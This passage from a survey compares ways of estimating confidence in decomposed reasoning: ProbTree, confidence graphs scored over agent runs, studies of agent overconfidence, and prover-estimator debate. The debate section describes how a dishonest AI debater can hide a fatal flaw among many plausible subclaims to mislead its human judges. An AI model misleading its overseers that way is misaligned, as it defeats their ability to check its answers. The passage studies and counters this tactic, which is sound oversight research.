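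ProbTree then works from the leaves to the root. It answers each question once from the model's memory and once from paragraphs that it retrieves from Wikipedia text. Above the leaves, it also answers from the children's questions and answers. Each time, the model writes a short explanation before its answer, and the explanation's score serves as the confidence in the answer. For an answer based on $n$ children, ProbTree averages the explanation's own score $e$ with the split score $d$ and the scores $s_j$ of the subanswers:

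$$s_{\text{children}} = \frac{d + e + \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j}{n+2}$$

Suppose the split scores −0.2, the explanation −0.1, and each of two subanswers −0.1. The average is −0.125, which is higher than the score of an answer from memory at −0.3. If one subanswer falls to −1.0, the average drops to −0.35 and the node picks the answer from memory instead, so doubt about one subanswer can make the node switch to another source.

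In the Harvard example, a retrieved sentence misled the model into naming John Harvard as the founder. From memory, the model gave the expected answer, the Massachusetts General Court, with higher confidence. For the Puritans' arrival in New England, the model answered 1620 from memory and 1630 from the retrieved text. The 1630 answer was right and had the higher confidence score.

### Results and ablations

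Cao and colleagues tested ProbTree on 500 questions from each of three datasets in which each question requires several facts. The table gives F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. IRCoT searches after every sentence of reasoning, and Self-Ask searches after every follow-up question.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, step by step | 46.7 | 23.1 | 39.4 |
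| One search | 53.2 | 25.7 | 48.1 |
| IRCoT | 60.2 | 34.2 | 63.8 |
| Self-Ask | 49.4 | 33.4 | 66.6 |
| ProbTree | 62.6 | 41.5 | 71.8 |

Adding a Google search snippet for each leaf raised ProbTree's score on HotpotQA to 64.1. The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part of the system at a time, start from that higher figure:

| Change to ProbTree | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
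|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the three answers at random | −10.9 | −16.5 | −19.8 |
| Take the most common of 9 answers | −1.7 | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| Take the most common of 15 answers | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| No answers from memory | −0.5 | −3.1 | −1.4 |
| No answers from retrieved text | −17.8 | −18.3 | −29.5 |
| No answers from children | −0.2 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| No split score | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

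The first row is weaker evidence for the confidence scores than it looks, because it compares them with random choice. Random choice often picks the answer from memory, which is usually the weakest source. A fixed rule that preferred the children's answer and then the retrieved text might have avoided most of the loss without any confidence scores, but the ablations don't include such a rule.

The row without memory is closer to a fair test. Every leaf has to use retrieved text, so ProbTree no longer chooses between answers at the leaves. Removing memory lowered F1 by only 0.5 to 3.1 points, although ProbTree had answered 18% to 41% of its leaves from memory.

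In the second and third rows, the model answers three or five times from each source, and the most common answer is chosen instead of using the scores. ProbTree, with one answer per source, did slightly better, although with 500 questions some of these small differences could be chance. Voting also gives a poor source as many votes as a good one. The later question-tree system in *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) still keeps the most frequent answer at each node.

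Cao and colleagues inspected 150 ProbTree answers that had been marked wrong. By their counts, 85 were either acceptable answers wrongly marked as errors or answers to questions with faulty reference answers. The other 65 were real errors, and in 16 of them ProbTree had produced the right answer but had given another one higher confidence. Cao and colleagues concluded that the confidence mechanism caused only a small percentage of the 150, but it caused about a quarter of the real errors.

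### Averaging hides weak subanswers

If every part of the calculation scores −0.1, the average is −0.1 whether a node has one child or three. Under the product rule, confidence would fall with each additional subanswer that has to be right. An extra child can even raise ProbTree's confidence. In the example with one subanswer at −1.0, adding a third subanswer at −0.1 raises the average from −0.35 to −0.30, although one more subanswer could now be wrong.

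A worker's doubt about a subanswer has even less effect higher in the tree. When each node has two children, a subanswer makes up a quarter of its parent's score and a sixteenth of its grandparent's. If serious doubt about a wall height lowers that subanswer's score from −0.1 to −1.0, the parent's score falls by 0.225 but the grandparent's by only 0.056.

A practical reason to average is that ProbTree compares the children's answer with answers from memory and retrieved text, each of which has only one explanation to score. If ProbTree added the scores, the first example would get −0.5 and rank below a memory answer at −0.3, even though all its parts looked sound. Addition would put decomposition at a disadvantage at every node. Averaging avoids this, but the result can't be read as the probability that the answer is right.

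### Token probability also measures wording

Most words in an explanation give little evidence of whether the answer is right. Suppose a worker explains a wall height in 20 tokens, giving 19 routine tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the height itself only 0.30. The score is −0.07. Adding 20 more routine tokens raises the score to −0.04, although the height is as doubtful as before.

In a pilot study by Cao and colleagues with HotpotQA questions, fully correct answers scored −0.109 on average, and answers with an F1 of 0 scored −0.176. Both scores would look good in practice. In one example, the model had to name the father-in-law of Philip III of Navarre. Using retrieved text, it named the wrong king with a score of −0.101, slightly better than the average for correct answers. ProbTree still got the question right because the answer from the child nodes scored −0.033.

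Scoring only the answer worked worse than scoring the explanation in the pilot, where the model answered each question five times and the researchers kept the most confident answer. Scoring the explanations gave an F1 of 47.8, compared with 47.1 for the plain baseline. Scoring only the answer tokens gave 43.7, and asking the model for its confidence gave 44.5, so picking the most confident answer can be worse than not picking at all when the signal is poor. One likely reason answer-only scoring did badly is that a model has already settled on an answer by the end of its explanation, so it repeats that answer with high probability whether or not it is right.

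### Choosing the maximum rewards overconfidence

ProbTree compares scores from different sources as if they were on the same scale. Suppose the school district looks up wall heights for 100 schools in two ways. A worker who reads the drawings is right for 80 schools and always reports 80% confidence. A model that answers from memory reports 90% confidence for 60 schools and gets 36 of them right. It reports 60% for the other 40 and gets 14 of them right.

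If the district always takes the more confident answer, it uses the model for the first 60 schools and the drawings for the rest. If the worker is equally reliable in both groups, the district gets 36 + 32 = 68 heights right, compared with 80 if it had ignored the model. The confidence it passes upward averages 86%, so the rule lowers accuracy and raises reported confidence.

Recalibration fixes this example. Past answers would show that the model is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence and 35% of the time when it reports 60%, so the rule would choose the drawings every time. Recalibrating a single worker does almost nothing to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, as the experiments on isotonic recalibration showed. But recalibrating each source separately changes which source is chosen, so it can make the chosen answers more accurate. The rule can work well when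 a source's high confidence is justified. If the model had been right on 57 of its 60 confident answers, taking the most confident answer would have given the district 89 correct heights.

Choosing the most confident answer causes some overconfidence even if no source is overconfident on average. Suppose three sources are each right 60% of the time and each reports 50% or 70% at random. In seven cases out of eight, at least one of them reports 70%. The highest figure therefore averages 67.5%, but the chosen answer is right only 60% of the time. In a tree, this selection happens at every node, and the inflated figures feed into the scores of the nodes above.

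Some evidence suggests that memory and retrieved text need different scales. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, compared the token probabilities of answers given with and without a document, and proposed calibrating the two before comparing them. They also found that when GPT-4o's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, the model followed the document 61% of the time.

Retrieved text can inflate stated confidence too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *NOVA* that two 8-billion-parameter models stated higher confidence when irrelevant passages accompanied the one that contained the answer. When the extra passages contradicted the right answer, confidence stayed about the same but calibration got much worse. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports good calibration when at least one of ten passages is helpful and worse calibration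 when none is. ProbTree uses token probabilities instead of stated confidence, and these may react differently. If they react the same way, ProbTree could choose an answer based on a useless search result over a correct answer from memory.

### ProbTree with newer models

The confidence scores are still informative with a newer and larger model. In *From Roots to Rewards*, Bahloul and Malberg (2025) ran ProbTree with Llama 3.3 70B and used a language model to grade the answers. ProbTree answered 71.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, 74.6% of 2WikiMultihopQA and 44.8% of MuSiQue, 9 to 15 percentage points better than a system that chose its sources at random.

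ProbTree did much worse with smaller models. In *PruneRAG*, Jiao, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that it got an F1 of 39.3 on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B and 26.4 with Qwen3 8B, while a single search got about 55 with either model. On the other two datasets, ProbTree beat a single search with Llama but lost to it with Qwen. Cao and colleagues had warned that their method needs a well-calibrated model, and that the only suitable ones at the time were a few with over 100 billion parameters. The researchers who ran the comparison have a competing system and used a different search engine.

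Trying every source at every node is at least cheap with a newer model. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran ProbTree with GPT-4.1 mini for about 0.5 cents per question on HotpotQA and 0.8 cents on MuSiQue. Running independent parts of the tree in parallel roughly halved the average time per question, from 12.8 to 6.8 seconds on HotpotQA and from 21.6 to 10.4 seconds on MuSiQue.

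Bahloul and Malberg also tried to avoid the problem of unequal scales by training a separate classifier for each source to predict, from the token probabilities, whether that source's answer was right. Their system tries the sources in a fixed order and stops at the first answer that its classifier accepts. It was right on 70.4% of HotpotQA, 77.0% of 2WikiMultihopQA and 44.2% of MuSiQue. That is about as accurate as ProbTree, with substantially fewer model calls. ProbTree always tries every source and made about nine calls per question.

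When Bahloul and Malberg trained the classifiers on one question set and used them on another, accuracy fell by at most 4 points. The corrections for arithmetic problems transferred less well, but all three sets here consist of multi-step questions about facts in Wikipedia, so the change was mild. Agents that learned by reinforcement which source to try were less dependable. The best of them reached 75.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA with about three calls per question, but the same design scored 62.8% and 52.6% when the researchers weighted accuracy and cost differently.

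### Confidence as a trigger for retrieval

A system that tries its sources in order only has to decide whether the current answer is good enough to stop, so it doesn't need to compare sources. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) points out that only the ranking of the answers matters for a threshold rule. If a model reports 90% when it is right 60% of the time, the operator can set the threshold above 90%, whereas ProbTree simply takes the highest confidence and has no setting to adjust. The threshold still has to fit the model. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) uses validation questions to choose a threshold for each model, and its system searches only when confidence falls below it. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) triggers retrieval with an average log-probability like ProbTree's, and shows that answers from memory become less accurate as this score worsens.

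*Thinker* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts such a trigger inside a system that splits questions. For each subquestion that calls for a search, the model first answers from memory. The system skips the search only if the model rates its own answer as correct and every token in the answer has a probability of at least 0.95. Using the lowest token probability instead of the average avoids the padding problem, since the doubtful wall height would score 0.30 however many routine words surrounded it. Wording can still lower the score, for example when the model's probability is split only between "9 feet" and "nine feet".

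With a 7-billion-parameter model, the check cut searches by 16.0% on TriviaQA and 17.8% on Bamboogle. Averaged over seven question sets, 45.2% of answers exactly matched the reference with the check and 44.7% without it, so the main benefit was fewer searches. The researchers report that 97% to 98% of the decisions to skip a search were correct, but they counted every skip as correct if the final answer was right. Among the TriviaQA questions that Thinker got wrong, two other models agreed that the subanswer given without a search was right in only 79% of cases.

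*PruneRAG* uses confidence to decide when to split a question. The system retrieves text first and accepts an answer only if its typical token probability is above 0.95. Otherwise it divides the question in two, or searches for the people and things named in it. Across three question sets and two models, its F1 averaged 5.45 points higher than the strongest alternative's. The confidence check accounts for only part of this gain. Removing it from the Qwen3 8B version lowered exact matches by 3.2 points on HotpotQA, 1.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.4 on MuSiQue. The check added about 0.1 searches per question, whereas Thinker's check reduced searches. The 0.95 threshold was the best of those that Jiao and colleagues tried on two of these sets, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new questions.

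Even a good trigger helps little if the model rarely remembers the answer. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, used token probabilities to choose between a Llama model's memory and retrieval. The model's average confidence in its answers from memory was 57.5 points above their accuracy, and even the most confident tenth were right only 24.1% of the time. Always retrieving was more accurate than choosing between the sources, and it reached more than 99% of the accuracy that perfect choices would have achieved. The researchers had generated the questions from the passages that contained the answers, which favors retrieval. Similarly, a model is unlikely to have learned the height of a particular classroom wall, so the worker should open the drawing however confident it is.

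## Confidence Reasoning Graphs, which multiply stated confidence up a tree

ProbTree needs token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal for their models, and its averaging hides a weak subanswer. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that multiplies stated confidences instead. An agent, meaning a language model that works through a long task with tools such as a code editor, first finishes its task. The tree then estimates the probability that the agent succeeded, but doesn't produce an answer itself. This makes the method more like Ought's experiment with film claims than like the paint tree.

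A Confidence Reasoning Graph (CRG) needs only the written record of one run. It requires no second run and no labeled examples.

### How a graph is built and scored

The root of the graph is the claim that the agent accomplished its task. A model develops this claim by splitting claims into subclaims that are each necessary and together sufficient, or by restating a general claim in terms of the specific task. Either way, a claim should be true exactly when all of its children are true. The instructions define success for each kind of work. For software, the agent must have met every requirement in the bug report and broken nothing else.

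The same model then searches the record for evidence about each leaf, cites the steps where that evidence appears, and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. The last label covers checks that the agent skipped or abandoned.

Next, a model states the probability that each leaf is true, in a separate call for each one. It sees the task, the leaf, the evidence for that leaf and a shortened record that stops at the last step cited. The prompt warns it not to treat a missing check as proof of failure. If $c_G$ is the stated confidence in leaf $G$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of leaves, the confidence at the root is

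$$F = \prod_{G \in \mathcal{L}} c_G$$

King and colleagues illustrate the steps with a small bug. The function "average" skips the last number in a list, so the average of 1, 2 and 3 comes out as 1.5 instead of 2. The root claim splits into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The model restates the first as "the repaired loop processes every intended position exactly once". At step 14, the agent runs the repaired function and gets the right output, which supports the claim. In steps 20 to 25, it tries to run the project's full set of tests but gives up because some software won't install. That evidence counts as unverified.

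Suppose the claim about new defects splits into two: the function still handles an empty list as it did before, and the other functions that use it still work. The example has no numbers, but if the three leaves get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the root gets their product, 0.68. Someone who had seen only the correct output at step 14 might have said 95%. If the tests had run and passed, the last two leaves might have received 0.97 each, and the root would have received 0.89.

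A user can trace a low figure to the leaf that caused it. In one real case, an agent doing office work tried to open a support case with an invalid status. The system rejected it, and the agent corrected the status and finished the task. The graph recorded the rejection but not the correction, so the leaf about following policy got 0.10 and the root got 0.08, although the run had succeeded. The model that scored the leaf may not have been given the correction, because its copy of the record ended at the last cited step. Ought's judges had the same problem with hand-picked quotes. But a user who followed the citation could find the correction and overrule the estimate.

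### Results on three sets of tasks

The main test covers 2,094 agent runs on three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs, EnterpriseOps-Gym of office work such as scheduling and IT support, and SkillsBench of long tasks with written instructions for the agent. The agents were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. They succeeded on 73% of the runs in SWE-Bench Verified, 39% in EnterpriseOps-Gym and 49% in SkillsBench. Two other models, Qwen-3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated the chance of success for each run.

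| Method and estimating model | ECE: SWE-Bench | ECE: EnterpriseOps | ECE: SkillsBench | AUROC: SWE-Bench | AUROC: EnterpriseOps | AUROC: SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Direct question, GPT | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Advice to reason as a tree, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Advice to reason as a tree, GPT | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
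| Ten true-or-false verdicts, Qwen | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Token probability, Qwen | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| CRG, Qwen | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| CRG, GPT | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

With Qwen, the graphs cut ECE to between 0.09 and 0.13, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 for a direct question. When King and colleagues resampled the tasks 10,000 times, this advantage held against every method except token probability, which the graphs clearly beat only on EnterpriseOps. The graphs cost 4 to 7 cents per run with Qwen, and the runs cost 15 cents to about a dollar on average.

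Calibration also improved with other agent software. On SWE-Bench tasks, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.05 for Codex and from 0.19 to 0.11 for Claude Code. But discrimination got worse for Claude Code, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.64 for a direct question.

The ten verdicts did badly because they measure how consistently a model gives the same answer. If Qwen assigns a 70% chance to a run having succeeded, "true" is its best answer every time, and ten such answers count as 100% confidence. On SWE-Bench, the verdicts' ECE of 0.24 is little better than the 0.27 that reporting 100% for every run would give.

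This kind of error is harmful to a user who acts on the figures. King and colleagues use a decision score, averaged over users with different tolerances for risk, that gives a successful run its confidence $c$ and a failed one $c + \ln(1-c)$. A failure at 70% confidence scores about −0.5, and one at 99% scores −3.6. Refusing every run scores zero. With Qwen, CRG scored 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14 on the three sets, a direct question scored 0.27, −0.57 and −0.33, and the ten verdicts scored −7.6, −13.7 and −13.9. The scores of −13.7 and −13.9 can't be right as described, because the paper caps the loss on any single run at about 8.2, but the verdicts would do poorly even with the cap.

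The token-probability method looks well calibrated for a different reason. Qwen calculated how likely it would have been to write the agent's last action, and the typical probability per token served as the confidence. On SWE-Bench, these confidences averaged 69% and varied little, while the agents succeeded 73% of the time. The ECE was therefore low, but the AUROC was 0.47, so the confidences did not help identify failures. The close match between average confidence and success rate was also partly luck. Using the lowest-scoring action of each run instead of the last raised ECE to 0.34 on SWE-Bench and lowered it to 0.13 on EnterpriseOps.

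### What the ablation isolates

Any of the method's steps could be responsible for the improvement. King and colleagues separated them in a test with Qwen on other runs, some of them on synthetic software bugs and the rest on EnterpriseOps tasks kept out of the main test:

| What Qwen did | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned as a tree and gave one figure | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
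| Built the graph, read it and gave one figure | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Built the graph, scored each leaf and multiplied | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Showing Qwen its own graph hardly reduced its overconfidence. Nearly all of the improvement came after it scored the leaves and multiplied the scores. Discrimination didn't improve, as the AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.73 without a graph.

The middle row is also the only one in which Qwen couldn't read the agent's record and had to judge the run from the graph alone. That may explain why its AUROC fell to 0.61 and then partly recovered. It can't explain much of the fall in ECE, because Qwen was badly overconfident in the top row even with the full record.

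King and colleagues then combined the same leaf confidences by different rules, which separates the scoring of the leaves from the multiplication:

| Rule for combining the leaves | ECE: EnterpriseOps | AUROC: EnterpriseOps | ECE: synthetic bugs | AUROC: synthetic bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Weakest link | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
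| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

Scoring leaves separately did not fix the overconfidence, since averaging their scores still gave an ECE of 0.51 on EnterpriseOps. Multiplying the scores lowered the overall confidence. The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest leaf score, was more overconfident than multiplication but ranked the runs better, so a user who only wants to know which runs to recheck would do better to sort them by that score.

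ProbTree averages the logarithms of the confidences, which gives their geometric mean. If a graph has $m$ leaves whose confidences have geometric mean $g$, their product is $g^m$, so the product differs from the geometric mean only in depending on the number of leaves. On EnterpriseOps, using the product instead of the geometric mean cut ECE from 0.45 to 0.13 but also reduced AUROC from 0.72 to 0.67. A large number of leaves therefore justified lowering confidence in general, but it was a poor guide to which runs had failed.

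A calibrated worker would give smaller claims higher confidence. If a claim deserves 0.95 and splits into two equal, independent parts, each part deserves about 0.975. A model that assigns 0.95 to claims of any size will lower the root's confidence every time the graph gets more detailed, even though the run has not changed.

### A lower figure or a better one

Agents are so overconfident about their own work that almost any reduction in their confidence helps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success before starting, after finishing, and again after finishing, this time with instructions to look for bugs. When estimating, the models could read the code but not run it.

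| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | After hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work didn't help the models recognize failures. All three distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work began than in an ordinary review afterwards, though the differences could be chance. For one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible patch that turned out to fail, it estimated 82%.

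Doubt that developed during the work wasn't much better. Claude's confidence fell as it worked in 97% of tasks, by an average of 46 points when it later succeeded and 38 when it later failed. Its average estimate went from too high to too low without becoming more useful.

Kaddour and colleagues distinguish better estimates from merely lower ones by comparing how far confidence falls on successes and on failures. Hunting for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it added nothing that recalibration couldn't add. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Bug hunting therefore seems to have added real information to Claude's estimates, although with 100 tasks the difference was not statistically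 significant.

King and colleagues don't report the fall separately for successes and failures, but AUROC gives a similar test. With Qwen, replacing a direct question with a graph lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-Bench and changed it little on the other two sets, so the graphs mostly just lowered Qwen's stated confidence. With GPT-5.6 Sol, AUROC rose on all three sets, with the largest rise on EnterpriseOps, from 0.50 to 0.67. GPT had been close to certain that nearly every run had succeeded, and scoring the leaves brought out doubts that weren't reflected in its single figure.

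GPT's results also show that multiplication can lower confidence too far. On EnterpriseOps, its graphs gave the runs an average confidence of 15%, but 39% succeeded. Its averages were also too low on the other two sets, by 14 and 9 points. Qwen's averages of 70%, 39% and 48% almost exactly matched its success rates. The product rule doesn't explain why multiplication suits one model but lowers the other's confidence too far.

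Qwen's good scores are close to what one would get by reporting, for every run, the agent's average success rate on that set. Those constant rates would get Brier scores of about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, while Qwen's graphs got 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. On the decision score, the constant rates would get about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15, slightly more than the graphs did. The graphs still gave roughly the right average without any labeled runs, over sets whose success rates ranged from 39% to 73%. An operator who has a few hundred labeled runs already knows that average and may gain little from the graphs.

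Recalibration also achieves much of the same effect. Temperature scaling, fitted on the development runs, reduced the ECE of Qwen's direct answers from 0.49 to 0.16 on EnterpriseOps and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench, but did not reduce it on SWE-Bench. After the same correction, the graphs still had lower ECE, at 0.07, 0.06 and 0.13. However, temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, which limits how much it can correct an overconfident model on tasks where agents succeed 39% of the time. Platt scaling can make that correction and would have been a fairer comparison.

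### Whether the leaves are independent

Multiplying the confidences is justified if the root is true exactly when all the leaves are, and if the leaves are independent given what the record shows. King and colleagues had three models check 300 graphs. On EnterpriseOps, the judges differed a lot in strictness, but all found many faults. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most lenient, judged that 64% of the subclaims in Qwen's graphs were necessary for the claim above them, and that only 48% of the restatements kept their meaning. GPT's graphs did better, at 80% and 74%.

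The judges also checked whether one subclaim implied or contradicted its neighbor. Between 77% and 97% of the pairs had no such overlap, depending on the model, task set and judge. That is encouraging but doesn't establish independence. If the agent misunderstood the purpose of the "average" function, the claim about the loop and the claim about the functions that use it could both be false, although neither implies the other. The bounds from the paint tree allow a probability anywhere from 0.65 to 0.80 that all three leaves in that example are true.

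Some of these faults make the root confidence too low, because overlapping leaves lower it twice for the same doubt and unnecessary leaves lower it for doubts that don't matter. Missing requirements and overconfident leaves make it too high. Good calibration at the root could come from these errors canceling. GPT's results suggest this, since the judges found its graphs more logical than Qwen's, yet its ECE was higher on every set of tasks.

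King and colleagues had marks only for whole runs, and nobody has checked whether leaves given 90% confidence are true 90% of the time. If people marked a sample of leaves, an operator could recalibrate the leaves' confidence before multiplying and would learn how much of the remaining error comes from dependence.

### People who multiply probabilities

One good reason to combine probabilities by arithmetic is that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. According to *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), they judge it to be too close to the chance of each one. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured this error in 29 students who learned by sampling how many marbles in each of several boxes were solid-colored. The students' estimates of the chance of drawing a particular marble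 from each of two boxes were 0.18 too high on average, and more experience with the boxes hardly reduced the error.

Most of the students seem to have averaged the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. For chances of 0.50 and 0.80, the right answer is 0.40, but an average with 80% of the weight on the lower figure gives 0.56. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids for the separate probabilities, and the overestimates shrank. Qwen read its own graph and still gave a figure far too high. It may have made a similar mistake, but the experiment doesn't show how it arrived at the figure.

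The evidence is less clear on whether forecasts improve when people state the parts and someone else multiplies them. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, studied 36 forecasters. Compound forecasts calculated from their separate and conditional probabilities were no better calibrated than their direct forecasts, and no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, however, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, and estimates built from conditional probabilities were more accurate and more consistent than direct ones. But these students reasoned about one related event at a time rather than listing everything that must go right.

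Long lists of stages can also make the final probability too low, an error that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that people who are reluctant to give any stage a high probability can drive the result toward zero by adding stages. If ten independent stages each deserve 98%, the chance that all succeed is 82%, but a forecaster who never goes above 90% for any stage will report at most 35%. Yudkowsky's main objection, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters don't condition each stage on the earlier ones, as exact multiplication requires.

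Estimates from a group of experienced forecasters show how large the gap can be. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, lists their median estimates for six premises that must all be true for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070: 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole was 1%. Using medians may explain part of the difference, because the median of each forecaster's product need not equal the product of the medians.

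Experiments with models have also given mixed results. niplav (2024) had GPT-4 forecast 100 questions both directly and by multiplying conditional probabilities. Multiplying gave a better log score, equivalent to assigning the actual outcome a typical probability of 81%, compared with 64% for direct forecasts. But the direct prompt allowed only a bare number, so multiplying may have done better because it gave the model room to reason. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 changes to a basic prompt on four models. The models' Brier scores were 0.007 worse when they were asked to decompose the event, a difference that could easily be chance.

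The paint tree multiplies quantities as well as probabilities, and the evidence on people is better for quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Direct estimates of the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were off by a factor of 93 on average, and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. Decomposition helped with five of the six very large numbers but hurt with three of the four smaller ones. For yearly immigration from Argentina, the average error rose from a factor of 4.9 to 47 with decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong warn that errors in the same direction compound, so two parts that are each 20% too high give a result 44% too high.

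Random errors in the reported confidences distort the product less than errors that all go in the same direction. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives how random error in the parts affects the result. In the paint tree, suppose four workers who are each right 80% of the time report figures that miss by about 0.05, independently and as often too low as too high. The product then typically misses the true 0.41 by about 0.05 as well. If all four report 0.05 too much, the product is 0.52, which is too high by about 0.11.

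## Prover-estimator debate, where subclaims may be chosen to mislead

Almost everyone who split a question in the earlier cases wanted the right answer, except Ought's experts, who had to argue for some false claims about films. Someone who wants a wrong answer to pass can choose subclaims that hide the mistake. Beth Barnes's *Debate update* (2020) describes this happening in tests of AI debate with people as debaters and judges. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack, repeating this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Barnes found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. She thought this obfuscated arguments problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

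*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic to illustrate how subclaims can mislead. A debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number, and nobody has published a fast way to do that.

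Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be true, but exactly one is false and nobody has any idea which. A worker who judges one step should report 99% confidence that it is true. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 99 of the 100 steps are true, but it is the same for every step, so the AUROC is 0.5.

| Arguments | Fair confidence in each step | Weakest link | Product | Lower bound | Share that are sound |
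|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hide one false step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Half hide one, half are sound | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lower bound is exact in both rows because no argument contains more than one mistake. But in the second row it is 50% for sound and flawed arguments alike. No rule for combining the confidences can distinguish sound arguments from flawed ones, because their confidences are identical. Rechecking ten random steps finds the flaw in one out of ten flawed arguments. If the dishonest debater can split each step into 100 substeps, an opponent who picks at random reaches the flaw once in 10,000 debates.

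### The protocol

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. The main theorem contained an error, which three further authors found and fixed for the revision of July 2026. In the revised version, an AI called the prover defends an answer, and an AI called the estimator only has to give probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
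2. The prover calls this estimate too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination using those probabilities. A fixed rule works out whether the claim would then be true, and the prover gains or loses accordingly.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new estimate, and the process returns to step 2.
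6. After the last split, the prover challenges the estimate for the chosen subclaim, and human judgment settles whether it is true.

In older forms of recursive debate, the honest opponent had to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can indicate that there is a flaw without locating it. Because it assigns probabilities to combinations of steps, it can put 99% on each of the 100 steps and 0% on all of them being true together. Isolated workers who each report on one step can't report that joint probability.

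### How the payoffs reward accurate probabilities

With $d$ splits, the rounds count down from $k=d$ to $k=0$. The prover's payoff in round $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{a_k\,(v_k-\hat p_k)}{\rho^{\,k}}$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and $a_k$ is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome $v_k$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Human judgment decides it in the last round, and the random draw decides it before that. The number $\rho$ (not a correlation here) sets how delicate an argument may be. Since $\rho$ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more.

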